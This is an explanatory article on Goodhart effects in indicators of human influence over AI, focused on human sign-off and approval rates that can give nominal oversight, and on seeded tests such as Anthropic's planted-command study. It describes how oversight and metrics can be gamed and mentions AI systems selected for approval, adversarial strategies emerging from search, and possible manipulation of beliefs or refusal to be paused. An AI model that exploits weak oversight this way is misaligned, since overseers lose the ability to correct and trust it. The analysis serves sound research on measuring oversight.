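# Goodhart Effects and Gaming in Indicators of Human Influence

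## What indicators of human influence measure, and why they come under pressure

An indicator of human influence is a recorded quantity used to infer how far people still shape what happens around them. Examples are the share of decisions that a person approves and the share of national income that goes to workers. Researchers propose such indicators because AI systems are taking over work and decisions, and because nobody can observe influence directly. Older statistics, such as money-supply figures and police records, became much less useful once people had reasons to make the numbers look better. This is called the Goodhart effect, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. The link between a figure and the thing it tracks weakens once someone selects on the figure or optimizes it. One cause is gaming, which means improving an indicator in ways that do not improve what it is supposed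 to track, whether or not anyone breaks a rule.

Much of the interest in measuring human influence comes from the debate on gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people could lose control of their societies through many small handovers to AI, without any AI system seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well largely because they need people to function. Firms need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and all of these people can refuse. If AI does the work, firms and governments lose that dependence and much of their reason to respond to a strike or a vote. The nearest existing case they offer is the rentier state, which lives on oil revenue and can be less responsive to its citizens. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines this scenario critically, calling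 it an unrealistic simplification to model technological progress without its embedding in society. Good measurements would be useful even to those who reject the forecast, since they would also help to show that it was wrong.

### The proposed indicators

For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of GDP and AI's share, counted separately from labour and capital. They would also measure the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest measuring the proportion of widely consumed content that people primarily created, the prevalence and depth of relationships between people and AI systems, and how well frontier models can move people emotionally or write persuasive prose. For politics, they propose tracking the complexity of legislation (as a proxy for whether a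 person can understand it), the role of AI in legal processes, policymaking and security services, and how effectively traditional democratic mechanisms influence outcomes.

These indicators differ greatly in how easily they can be measured. Labour's share is a statistic with a long history, and in the United States it has stayed near 60% for over a century. To measure the fraction of decisions "primarily" made by AI, somebody has to decide what "primarily" means at each company. The effectiveness of democratic mechanisms is hardly an indicator, because it is another name for human influence over the state, which somebody would still have to find a way to measure.

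Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that for many of these systems "we lack external reference points to measure their degree of alignment", where alignment means how far a system satisfies what people want. Engineers can calibrate a scale with a known weight, but economists have no economy in which people are known to hold exactly half the influence, so they can't calibrate labour's share of income in the same way. If that share fell from 60% to 50%, they could measure the fall precisely without knowing how much influence people had lost.

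### Influence as a counterfactual

Human influence, in the sense relevant to all these figures, is how much outcomes would differ if the people concerned had chosen differently. Other definitions are broader and concern what people could achieve across a range of possible aims. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) starts from power as the capability to attain a wide variety of goals, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset goals. The counterfactual definition is narrower, but one can apply it to a single decision and get an answer.

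The counterfactual definition of influence leaves out whether a person can steer the outcome. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an undated post on the forum LessWrong, imagines an AI system that hands someone a remote control to the universe without explaining the buttons. Every press changes a great deal, so the holder has enormous influence under the counterfactual definition but cannot steer anything. Counterfactual influence is therefore not enough for control, but it is necessary, so an indicator that fails to track it will also fail to track control.

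An invented benefits agency decides 100,000 claims a year. An AI system reads each file and recommends payment or refusal, an official signs the decision, and the agency reports at the end of the year that named officials approved 100% of the decisions. That figure is an indicator. When a reader uses it to judge how much officials shape the awards, it serves as a proxy, or stand-in, for their influence. If a minister ties the agency's budget to it, it becomes a target, which is an indicator with reward, penalty or reputation attached, and people have new reasons to produce the same number.

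The officials have influence to the extent that the awards would have come out differently had they judged the cases differently. Their ability to stop a payment by withholding a signature is little evidence of this. Suppose someone secretly reversed a thousand of the recommendations before the officials saw them. The officials' judgement had almost no bearing on the result if they signed nearly all of the reversed recommendations, and a great deal if they corrected most of them first. The agency would report 100% in both cases, because the figure covers decisions as they go out, regardless of what the official did beforehand. Overseers can run a milder version of this experiment, the seeded test, by placing known faulty cases among real ones.

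Over 250 working days, 100,000 claims come to 400 a day. If an agency had forty officials, each would review ten files a day and have about 45 minutes per file. If it had two, each would review 200 files a day and have a little over two minutes per file. The annual report would read the same in both cases. More time does not guarantee attention, but the agency with two officials is more likely to have nominal oversight, in which an official's approval is recorded but would rarely change the outcome. Effective oversight is review that detects faulty decisions and has the power to change them.

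### Wrong before anyone games it

Even before anyone games an indicator, it may lack validity, meaning that it doesn't track the right thing. The LessWrong post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that many proposed measures have this problem because they don't separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. It points out that everyone could use AI to write all of their code without necessarily losing anything important. A programmer who specifies what she wants, tests the result and throws out what fails may get closer to her intentions than when she typed every line herself. Adoption figures record who performed a task, but influence depends on who determined the result, so people's share of the work can fall while their influence grows.

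The post contrasts an artist who realizes a particular vision with one who prompts an image generator and picks from the results, which is closer to curation. A commenter gives the example of the piano, a machine that lets composers write music they could never have worked out with the voice alone. A naive measure of "music made by machines" would have counted the piano as a loss for humanity.

An indicator can also overstate human influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, considers teams of people and AI that outcompete people working alone, but whose output expresses different values from that of human-only teams. A count of people at their desks would stay the same despite this shift in values.

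Both errors occur in the benefits agency. The AI system was involved in 100% of the claims, and a named official approved 100% of them. The adoption figure therefore implies that people have lost all their influence, while the sign-off figure implies that they have lost none. Both figures would be the same for the office with forty officials and the office with two.

The post offers no data, but its objection rests on logic and does not require any. Kulveit and colleagues do not dispute it, and they list the difference between beneficial augmentation and problematic displacement among the open research questions. The post's remedy is to read adoption figures alongside other evidence, such as interviews with the people who use the AI, their ability to predict what the system will do, and tests of whether overseers approve examples they should flag. A commenter replies that such tests miss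 institutional failures, such as when a reviewer spots the fault but the organization does nothing because it is worried about liability.

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) treats finding metrics closer to the true goal and preventing gaming as separate but connected problems. An agency that keeps honest records can still publish a worthless figure if its metric is far from the goal.

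### Goodhart's observation and Campbell's law

When Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, its economists wanted to know whether incomes and interest rates could predict how much money people would hold. His work, published in 1970, suggested a fairly stable relationship for both narrow money and a broader measure, £M3, which the Bank came to prefer. The Bank used this result as one argument for lifting direct controls on credit in 1971. Within a couple of years the relationship for broad money had broken down, while the one for narrow money held. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) attributes much of the breakdown to the change of regime itself. Once banks were free to compete, they bid so hard for deposits that some well-placed borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they borrowed. These deposits counted towards £M3 but had little to do with spending.

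Similar relationships became unreliable in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and Goodhart noticed that the worst failure almost always came in whichever measure the central bank had chosen as its indicator. This led him to remark at a conference in Sydney in 1975 that a statistical pattern is likely to "collapse" when the authorities start relying on it to steer the economy. He called the remark a jocular footnote. *Goodhart's law* (2018), his first-person account reposted by a central-banking blog, says that it rested on limited empirical observation and grants that the oil shock and the property boom would have disturbed the statistics anyway. Another reason for caution is that central banks tended to choose the measure that had looked most stable so far, and a measure that looks best partly by luck will usually look worse later. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim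 and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four such mechanisms. The popular slogan about measures and targets, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern worded in 1997, does not distinguish them.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, proposed what he called "pessimistic laws" in a 1976 paper, reprinted as Campbell (2011). He argued that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely it becomes "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

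Campbell's clearest example is Chicago, where people trusted the census but suspected the vote, even though elaborate precautions surrounded the vote and very few surrounded the census. Jobs, money and power depended on the votes, while hardly anything had depended on the census until shortly before he wrote. To show how an indicator can damage the process it measures, he used police forces that were judged by their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, which raised the clearance rate but made justice worse. On the account Campbell relied on, the burglar had probably never committed some of them. Campbell described his evidence as mostly anecdotal, and both his cases and Goodhart's bear on human influence over AI only by analogy.

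Goodhart argues that a statistical link can fail even when no entry is false, because people respond to the new regime in ordinary, legal ways. Campbell adds that the pressure on an indicator grows with its use and, more alarmingly, that measurement can damage the thing measured. Both points apply to the benefits agency. While nobody cared about signatures, a signature was decent evidence that somebody had read the file. Once the agency must produce 100,000 of them, it has reason to hire people who sign quickly and to treat queries as delays. The indicator that was supposed to protect the officials' influence then reduces it.

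The missing reference points make this worse. Statisticians recorded incomes and interest rates separately from the money supply, so Goodhart could see when the relationship between them broke down. Human influence often has no separate measure to compare a proxy against, so the proxy can stop tracking it without anyone noticing.

### Who gains from a good figure

Firms have the clearest motive to game these indicators. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to be at a disadvantage against companies that cede control to AI, so a firm does best if it delegates decisions to AI but can still show a regulator a human decision-maker. States have the same motive, because automated administration is cheaper and more predictable, while elections and oversight boards give them legitimacy even if these institutions persist formally with less and less effect, as Kulveit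 and colleagues fear.

The bodies that measure an indicator may also have reasons to tolerate gaming. Goodhart observes in *Goodhart's law* that authorities that set a target often want to show it was met, so they may not intervene when they see the regulated party manipulating the outcome. For example, an oversight office whose own record depends on the agency's 100% sign-off rate has little reason to check how long each signature took.

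AI systems can also act as optimizers, even without any desire to look good. If an agency keeps the systems whose recommendations officials accept and replaces the others, it selects for acceptability, which only partly overlaps with being right. Some researchers would go further and give an AI system a metric of human power as its objective. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* develops such metrics and lists strategic manipulation of human beliefs and occasional refusal to be paused among the possible side effects.

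Organisations can also face pressure to look more automated. Investors have reason to favour businesses that scale without adding staff, so a firm may want to appear as automated as possible in a pitch and as supervised as possible in a compliance file. The benefits agency could use the same records to tell the finance ministry that AI handles every claim and tell a court that an official decides every claim. Neither statement would be false, because "handles" and "decides" are loose words. A reader who corrects every figure for exaggerated human involvement will therefore sometimes correct in the wrong direction.

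Most of the indicators are still only proposals, with no reward or penalty attached, including the new measures that Kulveit and colleagues suggest. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) recommends that organizations track over time how many members of decisive coalitions (groups whose agreement settles an outcome) are human, and check whether human decision-making could still be restored. This proposal is perhaps the closest to the counterfactual definition. *The AI Power Disparity Index* describes a composite measure of how power is shifting among those who build AI and those it affects, which is also still a concept. The website *Tracking AI Influence* already gathers figures on AI's role in the economy and culture, though collecting these figures does not by itself make them targets.

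Human sign-off is closer to becoming a regulatory target. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It sets no percentage, but an agency it covers benefits from showing that an official took part. Kulveit and colleagues propose that regulators go further and mandate human oversight for critical decisions, and they warn that the more value such a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it.

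## Four ways an indicator comes apart from human influence

The share of decisions that a named human approves can stop tracking human influence even when nobody tries to get around a rule. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for high scores also selects for measurement error. In extremal Goodhart, high scores come from conditions unlike those in which people learned to trust the measure. In causal Goodhart, someone acts to raise the score and in doing so breaks its connection with the goal. In adversarial Goodhart, another party manipulates the score for its own ends.

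In their model, a regulator cares about a goal, G, but can observe only a metric, M, and accepts whatever scores above some threshold on M. For the benefits agency, G is how much the officials' judgement shapes the awards, and M is the sign-off share. The regulator might be a minister who renews the budgets of the offices with the highest shares. She is selecting if she only chooses among offices without changing them, and intervening if she changes how an office works. Selection alone can produce regressional and extremal effects, but causal effects require an intervention.

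### Regressional Goodhart

Suppose the minister converts each office's sign-off share into a score, M = G + noise, where G is the office's influence and the noise is everything else that moves the score. One office's software might log a joint decision as five approvals, while another's might lose signatures whenever a clerk is on leave. These errors average zero across all the offices, but they average above zero among the top-scoring offices, because an error that raises an office's score makes it more likely to rank at the top.

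If influence and noise both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the minister can calculate how much to discount a high score. Let true influence have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and let the noise be independent of it, also with a standard deviation of 10. The variance of true influence is then 100 and the variance of the scores is 100 + 100 = 200, so half of the variation in scores is real. An office that scores 80 is 30 points above the mean, and on average half of that lead is real:

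expected G = 50 + [100 / (100 + 100)] × (80 − 50) = 65

The true values of offices that score 80 average 65, with a standard deviation of about 7, so fewer than 2 in 100 of these offices have a true influence of 80 or more. With less noise, the expected value is closer to the score. If the noise had a standard deviation of 5, the real fraction would be 100/125 and the expected value would be 74.

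The minister should still prefer an office that scores 80 to one that scores 70, because their expected true values are 65 and 60. The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* therefore denies that the regressional type is an instance of Goodhart's law, because the measure was imperfect before anyone used it and is no worse at the top. The post is right about this example, where an extra point of score is worth half a point of influence at every level. However, a minister who takes the 80 at face value overestimates the office's influence by 15 points, and her error grows as she becomes more selective. Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect the most fundamental of the four because it affects every inexact measure.

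### When large errors are common

The calculation above depends on the bell curve, under which very large errors are extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, keep the equation M = G + discrepancy but vary the distribution of the discrepancy. They show that the effect on the goal of selecting a smaller and smaller top fraction on M depends on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

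If the goal G and the discrepancy are both normally distributed, the correlation between M and G among the top scorers falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. If G lies between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy follows an exponential distribution, which has a heavier tail, the expected value of G rises as selection on M tightens and then levels off. Further selection then neither helps nor harms, which is called the weak Goodhart's law. If the discrepancy follows a power law, under which huge errors are much more common, the expected value of G rises and then falls. Further selection is then harmful, which is called the strong Goodhart's law.

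The harm arises because, under a power law, the larger the error a candidate needs to pass, the further its error tends to exceed that minimum. Suppose the threshold on M is 10 and the exponent of the power law is 3.5. Worthless candidates, with a goal value of 0, need an error of at least 10 to pass, and those that pass have an average score of about 16.7. Perfect candidates, with a goal value of 1, need an error of at least 9, and those that pass have an average score of 16. Among candidates above the threshold, a higher score therefore suggests a worse candidate.

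Extreme selection is "harmful" in this example only in that it loses the earlier gains. The expected goal eventually falls back to the average of all candidates, which is no worse than choosing at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a worst case, in which bad candidates have heavier-tailed errors than good ones. The expected goal then falls without limit, even though the errors average zero at every value of the goal.

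A high correlation between measure and goal gives limited protection when errors are heavy-tailed. By their rule of thumb, a correlation of 0.9 justifies selecting roughly the top half of candidates, and 0.99 the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require 0.99995. The rule is rough, and they find that harm can begin at much stricter selection when the goal also follows a power law.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, measured and true user satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The highest true satisfaction of any version was 56,539, but the version with the highest measured satisfaction had a true satisfaction of only 986. They do not regard this as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that choosing the version with the highest measured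 satisfaction can give a poor result even when the correlation is 0.8.

Most of these results assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. That cannot be true of the sign-off share, because the largest overstatements can only come from the offices with the least influence. If influence is also scored from 0 to 100, an office with a true influence of 5 can overstate it by up to 95 points, but an office with a true influence of 95 can overstate it by at most 5.

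*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption. For normal variables, the fraction of a high score's lead over the average that is real becomes (a + c) / (a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the discrepancy and c is the covariance between them. In the example with a noise standard deviation of 5, a is 100 and b is 25. With c = 0, a score of 80 implies an expected true value of 74, as before. With c = 25, it implies about 71, because influential offices also tend to have errors that raise their scores. With c = −25, it implies 80, because the errors of influential offices tend to lower their scores.

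In the normal case with dependence, the correlation among top scorers still fades, but the expected goal keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign. They also redefine the older terms, calling Goodhart's law weak if the expected goal stays below its maximum and strong only if it goes to its minimum. Under the newer definition, the power-law example above is only weak, although El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it strong.

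Dependence matters more when tails are heavy. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors occur with low values of the goal, and the expected goal shrinks towards its minimum of zero as the threshold rises. Doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to about a quarter if the exponent of the power law is 3, and to about a sixteenth if it is 5. A larger exponent means a lighter tail, so the lighter tail is worse here, the reverse of the result under independence. This is a single constructed example, but it shows that an auditor who knows how common large errors are must still find out which offices make them.

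### Extremal Goodhart

In a hypothetical office, five officials are responsible for 10,000 decisions a day. If each official reviews 20 files, together they sign 100 decisions, or 1% of the total. To report a sign-off share of 100%, each must sign 2,000, which cuts the time per file in a 7.5-hour day from 22.5 minutes to 13.5 seconds. A signature may be good evidence of control at 20 files a day and almost none at 2,000, so this office can reach 100% only when the sign-off share no longer measures control.

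Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal effects into two subtypes. In model insufficiency, the true relationship is the same across the whole range, but people have learned too simple a version of it. Suppose the share of faults officials catch falls by 0.001 percentage points times the square of the daily load. At 30 files a day the loss is 0.9 points, which an agency could easily mistake for chance. At 200 files it is 40 points. An agency that had observed only loads of up to 30 files might conclude that load hardly matters.

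In a change of regime, a different process takes over beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance. If officials need 30 seconds just to open and close a file, none of them can open more than 900 in a day. An official who signs more than that must be signing some files unopened, however conscientious they are. Careful measurement at small loads would not reveal this limit, though it might reveal the curve in the previous example.

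Several parties can cross such a limit together without any of them intending to. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, calls this accidental steering. In his model, each party raises the metric by less than the critical amount, but their combined increase exceeds it, and any further increase harms the goal. If four departments each send 300 files a day to the same official, each stays well below the limit of 900, but the official receives 1,200.

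### Causal Goodhart

Causal Goodhart occurs when an indicator is correlated with a goal, but changing the indicator does not change the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems with agents that are part of the world they act on, gives the example of umbrellas, which people carry when it rains but which do not cause rain. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three versions according to where the regulator intervenes, and each has a counterpart in the sign-off share.

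The regulator may intervene on a shared cause (influence ← staffing → sign-off share). Well-staffed offices review files properly and also keep complete records, so influence and sign-off share rise together. If the minister raises every office to the same high level of staffing, influence may well increase everywhere, but the remaining differences in sign-off share will come from chance differences in record-keeping, and she can no longer use the share to tell which offices are best.

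The regulator may instead intervene on an intermediary (influence → opened files → sign-off share). Suppose that officials who really decide cases open the files, and that the software accepts a signature only after someone has opened the file. If the minister then orders software that opens every file automatically, the sign-off share can rise without any change in influence. In the third version, metric manipulation, the minister raises the share directly by having the software enter an official's name on every decision. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that a regulator who understands the causal relationship exactly can still break it by intervening.

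A regulator who distrusts signatures might instead reward overrides, counting how often officials reject the AI system's recommendation. Overrides plausibly reflect influence as long as nobody is trying to increase their number. Once there is a quota, an official can log an override by changing the wording of a letter or moving a payment by a day, without changing the award. Officials could also meet the quota by reversing sound recommendations at random, which would change the awards without moving them towards any goal.

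Selecting offices by their number of overrides produces a different error. That number depends on the officials' influence but also on how often the AI system is wrong, which Manheim and Garrabrant would call an ignored additional cause. An inspector who picks the offices with the most overrides will therefore tend to find offices whose AI is often wrong. Because she has changed nothing in the offices, her error is regressional, or extremal if the additional cause behaves differently at high values.

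### Adversarial Goodhart

Officials who log trivial overrides to earn a bonus break the causal link between the override count and human influence, just as the regulator would by manipulating the count directly, but the officials have their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant class this as a cobra effect, after a possibly apocryphal story in which the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. The regulator's incentive adds the metric to the agent's goals, so the agent looks for a factor that moves the metric and that the regulator ignored or assumed was fixed.

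The definition of a "decision" could play this role for the sign-off share. Suppose an AI system decides a claim and no official signs off. The agency could divide the claim into five recorded steps, have an official sign four minor ones, such as confirming the address, and leave the assessment to the AI system. The sign-off share for that claim would rise from 0% to 80%, although the AI system would still determine the award.

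In what Manheim and Garrabrant call a non-causal cobra effect, the agent only selects. For example, the agency keeps the AI systems whose recommendations officials accept. This adds the agency's selection pressure to the regulator's and makes regressional or extremal errors worse, even though the agency has falsified no record and changed no procedure.

An agent can also exploit a metric without receiving any incentive from the regulator, if it knows in advance what the regulator will select. Manheim and Garrabrant associate this case with Campbell's law. In their model, the regulator's metric M is its goal G plus another factor X, and the agent picks options for which its own goal multiplied by X is high. Suppose a regulator licenses the AI systems with the highest sign-off shares, and X is how easy the screen makes it to click "approve". A vendor that profits from lock-in can then offer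 systems that are both hard to replace and easy to approve. A high product of lock-in and ease of approval need not indicate high lock-in across all possible systems, but it does among the systems the regulator licenses, so the regulator's selection serves the vendor's goal.

The adversarial type describes who acts, while the other three describe how the relationship fails. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* criticizes the adversarial type as too broad. In a reply under the post, Manheim accepts part of the criticism and says that all multi-agent failures are really single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. The adversary can be a solution found by a search, not only a person or a firm. *Embedded Agency* argues that a search through a large enough space of possible solutions is bound to include some that implement adversarial strategies, so training AI systems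 for approval could produce one that nobody intended.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

*Embedded Agency* suggests that the mechanisms tend to appear one after another as optimization increases, with regressional effects first, then causal, extremal and adversarial ones. A small pilot that shows only ordinary noise is therefore weak evidence that a target is safe. It is least able to rule out adversarial effects, because adversaries have a reason to behave well until the test is over.

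One way to detect a failing metric is to track it and the goal over time. *Better Call Reward* (2026), which studies the training of legal reasoning models, uses two diagnostics. The first is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over a moving window. It should stay near 1, and it drifts towards zero or below when the proxy stops tracking the true reward. The second, the regret gap, is the proxy's gain since the start of training minus a scaled version of the true reward's gain. The scaling is based on the relationship between the two in the first tenth of training. A growing gap means that the proxy is improving at the expense of the goal.

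Both diagnostics require a measure of the goal, so the benefits agency would need something like repeated seeded tests. The correlation is undefined if every office reports 100%, because the reports then do not vary. It also falls in the case that Majka and El-Mhamdi call benign, in which the goal is still rising, so a fall does not by itself show that anything has got worse.

Regressional effects have the simplest sign. When an inspector measures the high-scoring offices again by an independent method, their scores fall back towards the mean by a predictable fraction, whether or not anyone had an incentive to raise them. The inspector can correct for this by discounting high scores by that fraction, which gives what statisticians call a Bayes estimate, or by reducing the noise. If the inspector averages two measures with independent noise and the average is 80, the expected true value in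 the original example rises from 65 to 70. *Embedded Agency* notes that Bayes estimates are often too hard to compute, and they are only as accurate as the assumptions about how influence and noise are distributed.

Extremal effects appear as a bend in a plot of seeded test results against load, and they should disappear when the load falls. The obvious remedy is to stay within the range where someone has checked the relationship, for example by capping the number of reviews per official. A more formal version is quantilization, which *Embedded Agency* describes as a way of optimizing somewhat but not too much. One starts with a trusted collection of options whose average error is at most c, keeps the top fraction f by score, and picks one at random. The expected overestimate is then at most c/f. If the average error is 1 point, this bound is 10 points when choosing from the top tenth and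 100 points when choosing from the top hundredth.

An agency could apply this by choosing at random from the best tenth of the working arrangements it has already tried. It would still have to decide which past arrangements to trust. It would also be tempted to reduce the fraction f, because the measured results would improve at first, but they would later fail suddenly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a related result for AI systems, that optimizing an imperfect proxy can still improve on present performance if the system's capability is limited enough.

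Causal effects are hard to distinguish from regressional ones in ordinary records. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of how AI systems behave when trained against a learned score, notes that the two would look alike in its experiments. If long answers tend to be good only because informative answers are long, selecting for length yields longer answers that are no better, much as if length had been noise. To separate the two effects, the agency could randomly choose half of its offices, require more overrides there, and run seeded tests in both halves. If overrides rise but officials catch no more faults, requiring overrides does not increase influence, even though the two were correlated. The remedy is to change something that does cause influence, such as time per file or the authority to stop a payment, and to test its effect in the same way.

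Adversarial effects tend to follow the incentives. The change will probably begin when the regulator announces the target and be largest where the reward is largest, while unrewarded measures lag. Discounting for noise does not help much, because the agency being measured can choose the noise. A second measurement from a source the agency does not control works better, as do penalties for manipulation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* states that its results are not expected to capture adversarial effects, because its models were not powerful enough to produce them, and that the regularities it found may break down for models that are.

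Habituation may be the hardest case to classify. An official who has approved thousands of consecutive sound recommendations may stop reading them without deciding to. The records look like gaming, with quicker signatures, a perfect sign-off share and more missed faults, but no one is pursuing a rival goal. One could call the effect causal, since the agency's own stream of reliable recommendations changed how officials work, or extremal, since attention may fail only after a long run without faults. Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* offers an alternative classification that handles habituation better. It separates relationships that someone misunderstood from the start, those that later became outdated, and those that one's own intervention disturbed, which is the group that includes habituation.

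The distinction between gaming and habituation matters because penalties may deter an official who signs without reading to save effort, but are less likely to help one who believes she is still reading. To tell the two apart, an agency could suspend the bonus for signatures in some offices without changing the workload. Gaming should then decline, while habituation should continue. This test can mislead if the AI system's vendor deliberately starts with a long run of easy, correct cases to habituate the officials. Their inattention would then continue without the bonus, as in innocent habituation, even though the vendor had caused it to game the indicator.

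## Human sign-offs that do not amount to oversight

At the benefits agency, an AI system recommends an award and an official gives the final signature. To correct a faulty recommendation, the official needs time to read the file, information that would expose the fault, the skill to recognise it, the authority to change the award and a reason to object. If she lacks any one of these, the faulty award goes out, and the agency records the same signature as it would after a careful review.

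### Where a review can fail

Time for review is the easiest condition to check, because agencies usually keep records of staffing and caseloads. Reviewers have especially little time with AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce intermediate steps faster than their users can meaningfully review them.

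More time does not help if the official cannot see the fault. For example, if the AI system overlooks a doctor's letter and the official's screen displays only the system's summary of the file, the summary will look consistent because the letter is missing from it too. People are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, according to research on anchoring cited by Mitchell and colleagues.

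Automation can erode the skills of the people who oversee it. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an "irony of automation". The more a system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. An official who assessed claims by hand for ten years can compare a strange recommendation with that experience, which a successor who has only ever reviewed recommendations will lack.

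An official who finds a fault may be unable to correct it. If she can only comment on a claim, and the software settles it at midnight regardless, her review has no effect. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control by giving people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do so.

Reviewers may also have good reason not to object. The insurer UnitedHealth owns naviHealth, which makes software that predicts how many days of care a patient should need. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, describes internal documents from naviHealth. According to the article, the company's 2023 target was to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the prediction, and staff who missed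 the target risked discipline. UnitedHealth is defending a lawsuit over the software.

The share of faulty recommendations that officials correct is the product of the rates at which the five conditions are met. If each condition holds for 80% of the faulty files that met the conditions before it, officials correct only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the faulty recommendations, even though no single rate looks alarming. If officials have no authority to change an award, they correct none, and more training or time will not change that.

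### What an approval rate can reveal

The approval rate is the share of the AI system's recommendations that officials accept. A high approval rate alone does not show either that the system is accurate or that nobody reads the files, even though the measure looks more informative than the sign-off share.

Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, d the detection rate (the share of wrong recommendations that officials catch) and f the share of sound recommendations that they reject by mistake. Then:

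approval rate = 1 − e × d − (1 − e) × f

Suppose 1% of the agency's 100,000 recommendations a year are wrong. That makes 1,000 faulty recommendations and 99,000 sound ones.

| Officials' behaviour | Faults caught | Sound recommendations rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch every fault | 1,000 | 0 | 99% |
| Catch 13.6% of faults | 136 | 0 | 99.86% |
| Read nothing and approve everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
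| Read nothing and reject one file in 100 at random | about 10 | about 990 | 99% |

The 13.6% figure comes from an experiment with people supervising a coding tool and is only an illustration here. Benefits officials may perform differently.

The approval rates of perfect reviewers and reviewers who read nothing differ by one percentage point. Officials who catch 13.6% of the 1,000 faulty awards each year let the other 864 through, and their approval rate is 99.86%. Officials who reject 1% of files at random have the same approval rate as perfect reviewers, although they miss about 990 of the faults.

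Changes in the approval rate over time are just as ambiguous. The rate may rise from 99% to 99.5% because the AI system has halved its errors and officials still catch all of them, or because the system makes as many errors as before and officials now miss half of them.

The approval rate is more useful if an independent audit has established what share of recommendations are wrong. Officials cannot have caught more faulty recommendations than they rejected, so if 1% of recommendations are wrong and officials approve 99.9%, they detect at most 10% of the faulty ones. The actual detection rate may be lower, and measuring it requires something like a seeded test.

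### An experiment with a planted fault

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports such a test. Claude Code is a tool in which an AI agent writes and runs software. Under manual review, the agent asks the user for permission to run commands, and users approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. The rate alone does not show this because, as Anthropic acknowledges, most of the commands are probably safe.

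Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which shows that they will sometimes object. However, a user may reject a plan because she had something else in mind, so the gap between 39% and 3% does not measure vigilance either.

A planted fault gives better evidence of oversight. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts.

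Anthropic has an interest in this result because it published the figures to justify making its own automated check the default instead of manual approval. The setting was also artificial. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual.

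The fall from 17% to 5% also needs caution. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people rather than track one person's attention over a session. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it did not, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the faster clickers.

If the detection rate at the benefits agency fell by the same amount, the agency would issue 950 faulty awards a year instead of 830. Its approval rate would rise only from 99.83% to 99.95%, and a manager could easily welcome that as a sign that the AI system was improving.

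According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point used a mode that skips permission checks or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands, which are instructions to the computer's operating system. After that, a single click can authorise many commands that the user never sees.

### Habituation or earned trust

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for a similar decline among people reviewing code for real projects. They studied public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, where AI agents propose changes and human reviewers can approve them, request changes or simply comment. The sample was 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten of these proposals.

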